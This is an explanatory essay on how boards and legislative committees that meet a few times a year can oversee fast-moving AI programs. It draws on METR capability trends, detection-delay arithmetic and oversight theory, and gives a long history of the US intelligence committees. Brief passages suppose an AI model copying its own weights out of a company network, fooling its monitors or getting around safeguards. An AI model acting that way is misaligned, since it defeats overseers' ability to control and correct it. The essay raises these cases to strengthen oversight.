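# How boards and committees that meet a few times a year can oversee fast-changing AI programs

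## Why periodic oversight of AI programs is difficult

Large organizations usually place their most consequential programs under a senior review body, which is a board, committee or panel that has authority over a program but does not run it and meets about it only periodically. Examples include companies' boards of directors, legislative committees, and panels of top officials in government departments. The body's review interval is the time between two scheduled reviews, often a quarter or half a year.

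AI programs are hard to oversee periodically because they can change a great deal between reviews and because the people who run them control most of what their overseers see.

### What a senior review body does

Boeing's board of directors, for example, appoints the chief executive, approves large investments and questions managers, but it does not design aircraft. In the US Senate, the Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. Its members meet often but return to any one program only at intervals. They question officials, mostly behind closed doors, and write the yearly bill that authorizes the agencies' spending. In 2024 the White House budget office told each large federal department to set up an AI governance board, chaired by its deputy head, to oversee the department's own use of AI.

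Oversight bodies may be able to approve a plan, question the people responsible for it, stop the work or dismiss whoever is in charge, but few can do all four. A company board can replace its chief executive, for example, but the Senate Intelligence Committee cannot fire the director of the CIA.

Running an AI program means choosing which experiments to try, what access to give a new model, and whether to fix a fault tonight or next week. A board that made those decisions would be acting as management, and nobody would be left to check it. The separation between oversight and management is therefore deliberate, but it means the board may not know when to use its power to stop a program.

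### Changing programs and dependent overseers

Even a well-informed board or committee has difficulty keeping up with a fast-changing AI program, because the program it approved in March may be substantially different by June. A separate problem is information asymmetry: the people who run a program nearly always know more about it than their overseers do. Information dependence is more specific, and means that overseers learn about the program mostly from the people they oversee.

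Either difficulty can occur without the other. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly expert review backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, is based largely on published research, so it does not depend on any one company's account of itself. Its yearly editions still went out of date too fast, a problem that better sources would not have solved. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by the report's writers on the AI news site Transformer, announced the first of a series of interim updates. According to the article, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had been a recent development when the report first came out and had since become everyday infrastructure.

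A panel that depends on an operator for its information can be misled even when the thing it oversees changes slowly. A dam's structure, for example, hardly changes from one year to the next, so annual inspections are frequent enough. But if the operator owns the only instruments and writes the only summary of the readings, the panel can go on believing a false account for a decade. Monthly meetings wouldn't correct this, because the panel would still be getting the same account.

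AI programs tend to have both problems, and both lengthen the detection delay, the time between when a problem starts and when the review body learns of it.

Even unusually good access does not end overseers' dependence on the people who run a program. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a real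 concern, but a legislator who reads the assessment still has to take much of it on trust. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers shared its uncertainty, which suggests that the people who run a program do not always have a clear answer to give overseers.

### How much changes between meetings

METR also produces the best-known figures on how fast AI is improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the "time horizons" of AI models on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

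An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the group updates as it tests new models, explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, six times per task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and takes the horizon from the point where that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a job that would take a capable newcomer two hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster, so the horizon is not the time the model spent working alone. The even chance is also an average over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours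 and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

If a time horizon doubles every *d* months and a body meets every *t* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between meetings. For a quarterly board at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months instead, the slow end of the six to seven months that METR (2026) gave in January as the long-run trend.

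| Review interval | Growth between meetings, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth between meetings, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Quarterly | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Half-yearly | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Yearly | 10 times | 3.3 times |

At the slower rate, a body that met twice a year faced growth of about 1.8 times between meetings. It would now have to meet every quarter to keep growth between meetings at that level. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on their newer, harder tasks. If the trend held, that figure would rise to about 48 hours by a board's next quarterly meeting, or about 270 hours by the next meeting of a board that met yearly.

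A board can probably rely on the doubling time more than on any single model's score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, horizons would grow by a factor of between 1.7 and 1.9 each quarter, and between 8 and 13 each year. The doubling time could be off by more if METR's stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

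Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more serious doubt is whether the trend describes real work at all. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal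 AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

That is a good reason to treat the table as showing the pace on well-defined technical tasks, which is probably faster than the pace on messier work. But the figures needed to correct it come from the developers, so a review body that wants to know how quickly AI is changing a company's actual work has to ask the company.

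The multiples in the table also don't measure how much risk has grown. METR warned in its January note that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, since the remaining failures may be more complex and take more human labor to fix. Some jobs are not worth automating below a 98% success rate, and a 50% horizon is of little use for judging those. Risk also depends on what a model can access, who checks its work and how good the safeguards are. If a developer let an unchanged model alter training code without review, risk would rise while the time horizon stayed the same. A developer could also deploy a much more capable model with better safeguards and leave the risk about the same. Directors can use the table to judge roughly how out of date their last briefing is.

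### AI at work inside the company

METR's published time horizons are for public models. Testing a model takes at least a week or two, and the wait before publication can be much longer. By the time the results are published, the developer may already be using a stronger model.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. Some researchers count only models that the developer reserves for itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This definition suits a review body better, because a model that can alter the company's training code deserves a board's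 attention whether or not it is also on sale. Internal deployment is already common. The paper cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was widely used inside the company late in the model's development.

Once a model is public, directors and legislators can learn about it from customer complaints, journalists' investigations and outside researchers' tests. A model that only employees use produces none of these, and even the members of a board's safety committee, where a developer has one, will hear about it mainly from management. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", since companies use their best systems to speed up the research that produces the next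 ones. By the time a public release prompts a review, the decisions that shaped the model may be several months old.

Regulators have begun to ask for reports on internal use of AI models, but on a fixed schedule. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what developers should disclose about the deployments. They propose some questions that a director without technical training could ask management. How long do models typically run without a human steering them? What share of the changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? Has anyone tried to get a model to fool its monitors? They also suggest reporting test results at every major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner,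 so that news of a big change does not have to wait for the end of the quarter.

Developers have reason to be wary of answering in public, because details could reveal research strategy to competitors or help an attacker (or a misaligned model) get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators and auditors through secure channels. The concern about competitors applies much less to a company's own board, whose members already owe the company confidentiality.

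### The oversight gap

Oversight may increase and still fall short if the need for it grows faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes both from oversight capacity, which is the ability to oversee a process with the available expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Capacity can go unused, as when a board has full power to halt a project and a good technical adviser on call but never asks about the project.

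Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research could widen or narrow the gap in oversight. Automated researchers work faster than people and produce more code, experiments and decisions to review. Each decision may also matter more if the next model is a larger advance than the last. Staff who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI systems also leave extensive logs and can work under continuous monitoring that people would not accept, and AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than humans.

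The favorable effects are less certain for a senior review body than they look. Logs and monitors help those who can read them, primarily the developer. If a company needs fewer researchers, fewer people could tell the board that something is wrong.

Chan and colleagues propose measurements that would make the gap easier to see. These include the share of AI-generated work found to have defects, broken down by how closely humans checked it, and a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. If defects and AI involvement in high-stakes decisions both rose, that would be a strong warning. Chan and colleagues say some of these figures may be too sensitive to publish, and suggest sharing them with a select group such as auditors or key government decision makers.

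Someone still has to check the figures between meetings. One remedy is standing staff, permanent employees of the overseer who follow the program all year and can give the board or committee its own source of information, if the program's managers give them access. Another is a tripwire, a threshold set in advance that requires a stated action when crossed, even if no meeting is due. It works only if someone reliable is measuring. A third is an incident report, a notice of a specified kind of event that must be sent to an overseer within a fixed time. It usually depends on the program's own people to notice the event and acknowledge that it qualifies.

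## How review frequency and information quality trade off

A board that hears about problems too late can meet more often or try to get better information at its existing meetings. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each option would help, and shows that extra meetings sometimes don't help at all.

### A simple model of detection delay

The following illustrative model does not come from the research literature. A senior review body meets every *T* days. A problem starts at a random time between two meetings, and the body has probability *q* of finding it at each later meeting, regardless of what happened at earlier meetings.

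On average, the problem is *T*/2 days old when the first meeting takes place. The body needs 1/*q* meetings on average to uncover it, so it sits through 1/*q* − 1 fruitless meetings first, and each of those adds another *T* days. The expected detection delay is therefore:

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

A quarterly board (*T* = 90) with an even chance of spotting a problem at each meeting (*q* = 0.5) takes 135 days on average to spot it, which is longer than the 3.6 months in which METR's time horizons double. The delay would fall to 45 days if the board met monthly, or if it still met quarterly but spotted every problem at the first opportunity. The table gives the delay in days for other combinations, counting a month as 30 days.

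| Review interval | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 | 45 | 105 | 285 |
| Quarterly | 45 | 135 | 315 | 855 |
| Half-yearly | 90 | 270 | 630 | 1,710 |
| Yearly | 180 | 540 | 1,260 | 3,420 |

A board that meets monthly and has a 10% chance of spotting a problem at each meeting takes slightly longer on average to find it than a board that meets every six months and has a 50% chance. A board that already catches every problem at the first meeting after it arises can reduce the delay further only by meeting more often.

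Some problems take much longer than average to reach the board. If a board meets quarterly and has an even chance of catching a problem at each meeting, one problem in eight will go unnoticed at three meetings, so the board will learn of it at least nine months after it began.

More frequent meetings may also each be less informative, because staff have less time to prepare and directors less time to read. If moving from quarterly to monthly meetings lowered *q* from 0.5 to 0.2, the delay would still be 135 days.

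Now suppose that an incident report reaches the body *L* days after the problem starts, with probability *a*. If no report comes, the body has to find the problem at its ordinary reviews. The expected delay is then about:

*aL* + (1 − *a*) × *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

If four problems in five lead to a report (*a* = 0.8) and the report takes three days (*L* = 3), the quarterly board's delay falls from 135 days to about 29. To do as well through meetings alone, it would have to meet about every 20 days. (The calculation ignores reviews that would have caught the problem before the report arrived, but with these numbers that changes the answer by only half an hour or so.)

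Of those 29 days, 27 come from the one problem in five that nobody reports. Receiving reports after one day instead of three would save less than two days on average, whereas raising the share of reported problems from 80% to 90% would save 13. People drafting a reporting rule should therefore probably focus more on which events count and who has to report them than on the exact deadline. Emergencies are an exception. If an AI model is copying its own weights out of the company's network, three days may be far too long, whatever the average delay is. A legal deadline usually runs from when someone notices the event, so *L* has to include the time before anyone notices it.

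### When every briefing omits the same fact

The formula assumes that each meeting has an independent chance of finding the problem, but the same managers often write every briefing, using the same template and having the same reasons for leaving something out.

Suppose two boards meet quarterly, and each uncovers half of all new problems at the first meeting. Board A's managers are candid but disorganized, so each meeting has an independent 50% chance of revealing a given problem. Board B's managers always report half of the problems and withhold the rest. Four meetings after a problem starts, Board A has a 94% chance of knowing about it, while Board B still has a 50% chance. Meeting monthly would raise Board A's chance of knowing within a year to more than 99.9% but leave Board B's at 50%.

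Board B's records would also look better. The problems it hears about reach it at the first meeting after they arise, 45 days later on average, just as they would reach a perfectly informed board, while Board A keeps discovering problems that are six months old. Directors who never come across an old problem may have excellent managers, but they can't tell that from their minutes.

Incident reports can fail in the same way. The 29-day figure is based on the assumption that ordinary reviews eventually catch any event nobody reported. If the people who decide not to report an event also keep it out of the briefings, the reviews will not catch it either.

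Even a weak source of information helps if the managers don't control it. Suppose a board's standing staff use their own access to look at the program every week, and each look has a one-in-ten chance of finding a problem that managers are withholding. The staff would take about 67 days on average to find a problem the board would otherwise never have learned about. Frequent looks help because each one is a new chance to find the problem. Weekly looks would add very little if the staff read only the managers' dashboard.

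### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers can look for problems themselves or rely on other people to raise them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called the first approach "police patrol" oversight and the second "fire alarm" oversight, and political scientists still use those names. In police patrol oversight, the US Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and deter violations. Examples include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

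Patrols take overseers' time, while alarms shift most of the monitoring to people who already have a reason to do it. In the delay model, patrols can raise *q* or shorten *T*, and alarms add reports that can arrive between scheduled reviews.

McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mostly on alarms, but later data were less clear. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) cites work by the political scientist Joel Aberbach suggesting that patrols had become more common than alarms, at least in the areas of domestic policy he studied. The most frequent method of oversight in Aberbach's data was congressional staff talking to agency personnel. Hearings, which involve the legislators themselves the most, came third. Staff could therefore do much of the patrolling between members' meetings.

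Fire alarms work only if someone can see the fire and is willing to raise the alarm, and secret programs have few such people. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, told Good Authority that Congress can use think tanks and interest groups to fill gaps in its knowledge of other policy areas, but that the executive branch always knows far more about its own intelligence activities. An article in War on the Rocks calls the congressional intelligence committees the last line of defense because they get much less help from watchdog groups, journalists and private citizens than other committees do. If a developer uses an AI model only internally, its employees have to raise the alarm, and they may fear for their jobs or assume that a colleague has already spoken up.

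Overseers also have to decide whether to believe an alarm. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three ways a legislator can learn about an agency. Monitoring the agency directly takes a lot of time and gives up some of the benefit of delegating the work. The legislator can ask the agency itself, which probably has the answer but may not want to share it. Consulting knowledgeable outsiders takes less effort, but they may have an agenda of their own.

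In Lupia and McCubbins's formal model, a legislature has to accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing exactly what it would do. The legislature can spend resources to find out, or listen to an informant who may be lying. Anyone who sends a message has the opportunity to lie, so the legislature has to work out whether the informant has a motive. If it can't, it may learn nothing from the message. Lupia and McCubbins argue that delegation turns into abdication when legislators cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones, even if they keep every power to reward and punish. They are fairly optimistic about Congress because they think it has many ways to influence informants' incentives.

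A self-interested report can still be useful if the reader knows the motive behind it. An AI company has reason to exaggerate a rival's safety failure and play down its own, so a regulator should give more weight to a company's admission that an incident was serious than to its assurance that the incident was minor.

### Formal and real authority

A board with full legal power over a program may still have little control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions).

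In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. Each puts effort into investigating, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she isn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because at least one of the projects would be very bad for her and she can't tell which. This is sensible if their interests overlap enough that the recommendation is better for her than a blind guess or doing nothing.

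If the superior's favorite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favorite is worth a fraction α of that on average, her expected payoff before subtracting the cost of her own effort is:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Suppose, for illustration, that directors are informed about 20% of the choices that come before them and managers about 90%. The directors then make 20% of the decisions, and the managers effectively make 90% of the rest, or 72% of the total, although the minutes would still show board approval for every project that went ahead. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to recommend anything.

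Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates. A superior with too many projects learns less about each. When a decision is urgent, she stops investigating sooner, because each day of checking uses up part of the project's useful life. They give the example of directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have little choice but to approve it. A board that first hears about a new AI model a few days before its release is in a similar position, particularly if a competitor is about to release one too.

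The model also helps to explain why managers withhold information. A superior who knows more is more likely to overrule her subordinate, so he gains from telling her more only if he expects her choice to suit him better than the chance of getting his own way. If he is well informed and wants something quite different from her, he is better off keeping quiet. Giving a board a stronger veto could therefore lower *q*, because managers would have more to lose by being candid. When the two sides want similar things, the superior's authority can instead encourage the subordinate to share what he knows.

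In this model, close supervision also makes subordinates put less effort into finding good projects, because they expect to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an organization should keep superiors somewhat overloaded, so that subordinates believe superiors won't interfere too much. This advice may suit a company looking for product ideas, but it is much less convincing for safety. Aghion and Tirole point out that their result does not carry over to cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking makes the subordinate behave better. A board might reasonably let researchers choose their experiments while checking closely whether anyone has bypassed the company's access controls.

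An uninformed superior also has some leverage if the subordinate can prove what he knows. She can refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful option. She or someone working for her must be able to verify that evidence, so he would need to provide something like test logs that an outside auditor can check, rather than a manager's assurance that the tests went well.

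### Fixed dates or random inspections

Overseers who do their own checks have to decide whether to announce them. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator and a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality tends to persist but can change at any time, and the firm's effort makes improvements more likely and declines less likely. The regulator cannot see this effort, but it can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's current quality to the public. The firm earns more when the public thinks well of it, and there are no fines. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule that gives the firm a reason to work as hard as it can at all times.

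In this model, inspections motivate the firm and give the regulator information that can improve other decisions, such as which schools to send children to.

Random inspections are the cheapest way to motivate the firm. With fixed dates, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next one is far away. It may then engage in "window dressing", improving things shortly before the inspectors arrive. To keep the firm working just after an inspection, the regulator has to schedule inspections close together, which creates more pressure than necessary during the rest of the cycle. If an inspection is equally likely every day, the pressure stays constant and the regulator doesn't pay for more inspections than it needs.

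Random inspections can be much less frequent than fixed ones and still keep the firm working. Let *k* be the cost of effort, *r* the rate at which the firm discounts the future, and λ the rate at which quality can change, and define *z* = *k*(*r* + λ)/λ. The longest fixed interval that keeps the firm working is ln(1/*z*)/(*r* + λ). Random inspections must average a rate of (*r* + λ)*z*/(1 − *z*). In one of the paper's examples, *k* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and λ = 1, so *z* = 0.22. If time is in years, the regulator has to inspect every 1.4 years on fixed dates, but only every 3.2 years on average at random.

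Fixed inspection dates are better than random ones for gathering information. An inspection soon after the last one will probably find that nothing has changed, so the regulator does better to wait until it is uncertain enough to justify another. Random timing wastes some inspections on firms the regulator has just inspected.

Varas and colleagues therefore find that fixed dates are optimal when the regulator mainly wants information, when inspections are cheap, or when the firm needs little encouragement. They cite US aviation rules, which require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Random inspections are optimal when inspections are expensive, when effort costs the firm a lot, or when quality changes so quickly that a firm could easily raise it just before a scheduled inspection. When the regulator wants both to gather information and to encourage the firm, the best schedule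 can combine a fixed period without inspections, some chance of one at the end of that period, and then random inspections at a constant rate.

Evidence from workplaces shows that random inspections can work, but not that they work better than scheduled ones. Varas and colleagues cite a natural field experiment in which injury rates fell by 9.4% at companies subject to random safety inspections, compared with companies that inspectors did not visit.

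AI programs change quickly, which is an argument for at least some random checks. A board can hardly meet at random, but its staff or an outside auditor could examine access logs or rerun a safety test on randomly chosen days. The board could then keep its fixed meetings for decisions that need complete information.

The best date for a single review depends on a different trade-off. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers an employer who can't pay large bonuses and uses a review to decide whether, and on what terms, an employee will continue. A later review rests on more evidence but leaves less future work to offer as a reward. A very early review is worse than none, because it reveals almost nothing. A board reviewing a long training run probably faces a similar trade-off, since near the end it knows more about the model but has less of the run left to change.

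### What the models leave out

Varas and colleagues assume that an inspection reveals the firm's quality completely, which means setting *q* at 1. They work out when to inspect, but their results don't help inspectors who see only what managers choose to show them. For those inspectors, a surprise visit can be just as uninformative as a scheduled one.

The main model also leaves out fines, outside news and what inspections cost the firm. Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would favor fixed dates, because firms would then need less additional pressure. In an extension of the model, bad news often leads to more frequent inspections. They do not work out the best schedule when firms report their own problems, but note that some firms already must. One US association that accredited child care centers required them to report any critical incident within 72 hours. Varas and colleagues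 think such reports could spare regulators some unnecessary inspections.

Real programs also have more than one kind of quality. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency whose overseer can see only some of its efforts and can only veto its rules. Oversight can improve the agency's work, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer sees and too little into the rest. An AI developer whose board follows five safety measures might improve those five and neglect a sixth that matters more.

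The detection-delay model also leaves out the time between the body learning of a problem and acting on it. An incident report that arrives on the third day does little good if nobody is allowed to act on it until the next quarterly meeting, about six weeks away on average.

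## The US congressional intelligence committees and their permanent staff

The House and Senate intelligence committees rely on part-time members and a full-time staff to oversee secret programs. The Senate created its committee in 1976, and the House created its own in 1977. For nearly three decades before that, a few senior legislators had overseen the CIA, mostly through private conversations with its director.

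### Oversight on trust

When Congress established the CIA in 1947, the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber took responsibility for it. Each of the four formed a small, informal subcommittee, usually led by the full committee's chairman and supported by one or two staff members. *The Agency and the Hill*, a history by Snider that the CIA published in 2008, describes secret meetings, often called at short notice and usually without a transcript. The subcommittees had nowhere to store classified papers, so members gave their notes to the CIA for safekeeping. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met just once in 1951.

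The CIA often wanted more attention from Congress than it got. Snider's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers* (1997) quotes one official as recalling that "we practically had to beg them to hold hearings". In 1968 the four committees received a total of eight briefings. Some senior members preferred it that way. Senator Leverett Saltonstall told the Senate in 1956 that he would personally rather not know about some subjects, and the Senate later rejected a proposal for a joint intelligence committee by 59 votes to 27.

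The chairmen were also short of time because they oversaw both intelligence and the Defense Department. George Cary, who once managed the CIA's relations with Congress, said that either job could fully occupy a member, and that intelligence "came up short".

The committees got their information from the CIA. In 1959 its director, Allen Dulles, briefed all four on Soviet strategic strength without telling them that the information came mainly from U-2 spy planes flying over the Soviet Union. They found out in 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Most members said they understood why Dulles had not told them.

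This arrangement collapsed in December 1974, when the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War and kept files on as many as 10,000 citizens. Most overseers had not known about it, but a few had. In 1973 William Colby, who was about to become the CIA's director, had told the chairmen of both armed services committees and Lucien Nedzi, who led the House subcommittee on the CIA, about a 693-page internal collection of alleged misdeeds. All three agreed to keep it quiet, so better information alone would not have fixed the problem.

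### The Church and Pike inquiries

In January 1975 the Senate set up an investigating committee under Senator Frank Church. Earlier overseers had summoned the CIA director when they had questions, but Church's committee asked for documents and for access to CIA employees. In 15 months it held 126 formal hearings and conducted more than 800 interviews. The committee concluded in its final report that the CIA had sometimes broken the law and that the agency's overseers had known too little to prevent many of the abuses, but it rejected Church's own description of the CIA as a "rogue elephant". Church considered a permanent intelligence committee the most important of its recommendations.

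The House inquiry went badly. Its first chairman, Nedzi, stepped aside after the press revealed that he had known about the CIA's list of misdeeds. His successor, Otis Pike, investigated whether the intelligence agencies were worth their cost and how well they had predicted world events. Pike's committee gave the CIA one day to comment on a 338-page draft, then voted to publish it without the security review it had promised. The full House blocked publication by 246 votes to 124, but someone leaked the report.

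The Senate created its permanent committee in May 1976. The House waited until July 1977, partly because Pike's inquiry had left bad feeling. Both new chairmen believed that the agencies would share secrets only with a committee that could keep them, so they set up secure offices, avoided publicity and hired several senior staff from the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department.

The Senate committee had 15 members, and the majority party could have at most one more seat than the minority. Senators had to leave after eight years, so that they would not grow too close to the agencies. Within two years the committee had a staff of 50 and its House counterpart had 20. The director of the CIA could comment on candidates for Senate staff jobs but could not veto them.

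### Powers and staff

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. President Jimmy Carter first imposed this duty on the agencies by executive order in 1978, and Congress made it law in 1980. The duty also covers illegal activities and significant failures, which makes it a broad form of incident reporting. The agencies must also hand over any document either committee requests. They can restrict who sees a sensitive document, but they can't withhold it on the grounds that sharing it would expose intelligence sources.

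However, the committees have no veto. The U.S. Code's *General Congressional oversight provisions* (2011) specify that the duty to inform them does not require their approval before an activity starts.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* also requires the president to sign a "finding" for any covert action, which means secretly influencing events abroad while hiding the US government's role. The finding is a formal decision that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The first version of this rule, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, was meant to stop presidents from denying knowledge of an operation. The finding normally goes to both committees, though in exceptional cases the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

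The committees' yearly authorization bill also gives them some control over spending. Since 1986 the agencies have been allowed to spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized. The exceptions are a reserve fund and transfers between programs, both of which require advance notice to the committees. If Congress refuses to fund an activity, the agencies may not pay for it with other funds. The appropriations committees still have to provide the money.

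Permanent staff do most of the detailed work. Snider found that members rarely looked into the CIA's budget beyond asking whether it had gone up or down, except when it funded covert action. Staff analyzed the rest. Staff could also check the CIA's account of events in person. In 1984 some senators worried that weapons meant for Afghan rebels were disappearing in transit, so a staff member went to Pakistan to trace the supply line. CIA officers objected strongly but eventually let the inquiry go ahead.

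The committees also get information from the CIA's inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside. The CIA has had an inspector general since 1952 but originally treated the reports as internal documents. A 1989 law made the inspector general a presidential appointee, confirmed by the Senate, who reports to the committees twice a year. The director can stop an investigation, but the committees must hear about it. The committees can also ask the inspector general to look into matters that their own staff can't handle.

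Since 1998, CIA employees have been able to take a complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and should go to the committees. If the inspector general doesn't forward it, the employee can go to the committees directly, but only after telling the CIA's management. That condition may well discourage employees whose complaint is about their managers.

### Mines in Nicaragua's harbors

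In September 1983 President Ronald Reagan signed a finding that let the CIA support the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Early in 1984 the CIA stepped up the campaign and helped lay mines in Nicaraguan harbors. On April 6 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA was behind the mining. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee and usually a strong defender of the intelligence agencies, was furious that he had not known.

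The CIA's director, William Casey, replied that he had mentioned the mining at two committee hearings and briefed another member separately. Most committee members thought something so close to an act of war needed far more emphasis. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12, and Casey eventually apologized.

Casey may have been telling the truth about the hearings. A manager can mention an important fact in a briefing and still leave listeners unaware of it, especially if they hear it only once among many other details.

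The remedy was a written agreement later in 1984, the Casey Accords. The CIA agreed to send a "scope paper" with each finding, describing the planned activities and their risks and benefits. It also agreed to tell the committees about new activities under an existing finding if they were politically sensitive or had needed the president's approval. A finding could cover years of operations, so the committees needed to know when an operation they already knew about changed substantially. A board that approves an AI project likewise needs to know if managers later give the model new tools or wider access.

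In 1986 Casey and the Senate committee's leaders added a promise that the committee would be told before the CIA first supplied significant military equipment in an ongoing operation. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that they reportedly agreed to this several months after Reagan had signed a secret finding to send missiles to Iran. The committees didn't know about that finding at the time of the agreement.

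### Arms for Iran

In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies involved in intelligence from supporting the contras. By then the staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy advisers in the White House, had begun raising money for the rebels from foreign governments and private donors. In 1985 the staff became involved in selling missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in the Middle East. They later used some of the profits to supply the contras.

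The CIA helped transport a shipment of missiles in November 1985, and its deputy director then insisted on a presidential finding. Reagan signed one on December 5 that approved the shipment retroactively, and another on January 17, 1986, that covered future sales. In both, he directed the CIA not to notify the committees. The committees found out in November 1986, nearly ten months after the second finding, once a Lebanese magazine had exposed the sales.

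In 1985 the committees demanded updates every two weeks on the CIA's dealings with the contras, and their staff visited CIA sites in Central America. The committees repeatedly asked whether the US government was behind the weapons the contras were obviously getting, and officials said it was not. Some of the CIA officers who briefed them knew about the White House operation, tried to learn as little about it as possible, and gave answers that a court later found false or misleading. More frequent briefings didn't help because the officers withheld the same information each time.

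Two special committees of Congress investigated jointly, and their staff reviewed 300,000 documents and interviewed 500 witnesses. The committees recommended that presidents notify Congress within 48 hours of approving any covert action, without exception. Under existing law, a president who gave no advance notice only had to inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion".

That phrase was open to broad interpretation. The Justice Department (1986) argued that a president could wait at least until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success. On that reading, a hostage negotiation could stay secret for years if it lasted that long. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations both opposed a strict limit, saying it was too rigid and could constrain a future president in an emergency. The committees objected that oversight means little if the president alone decides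 when it begins.

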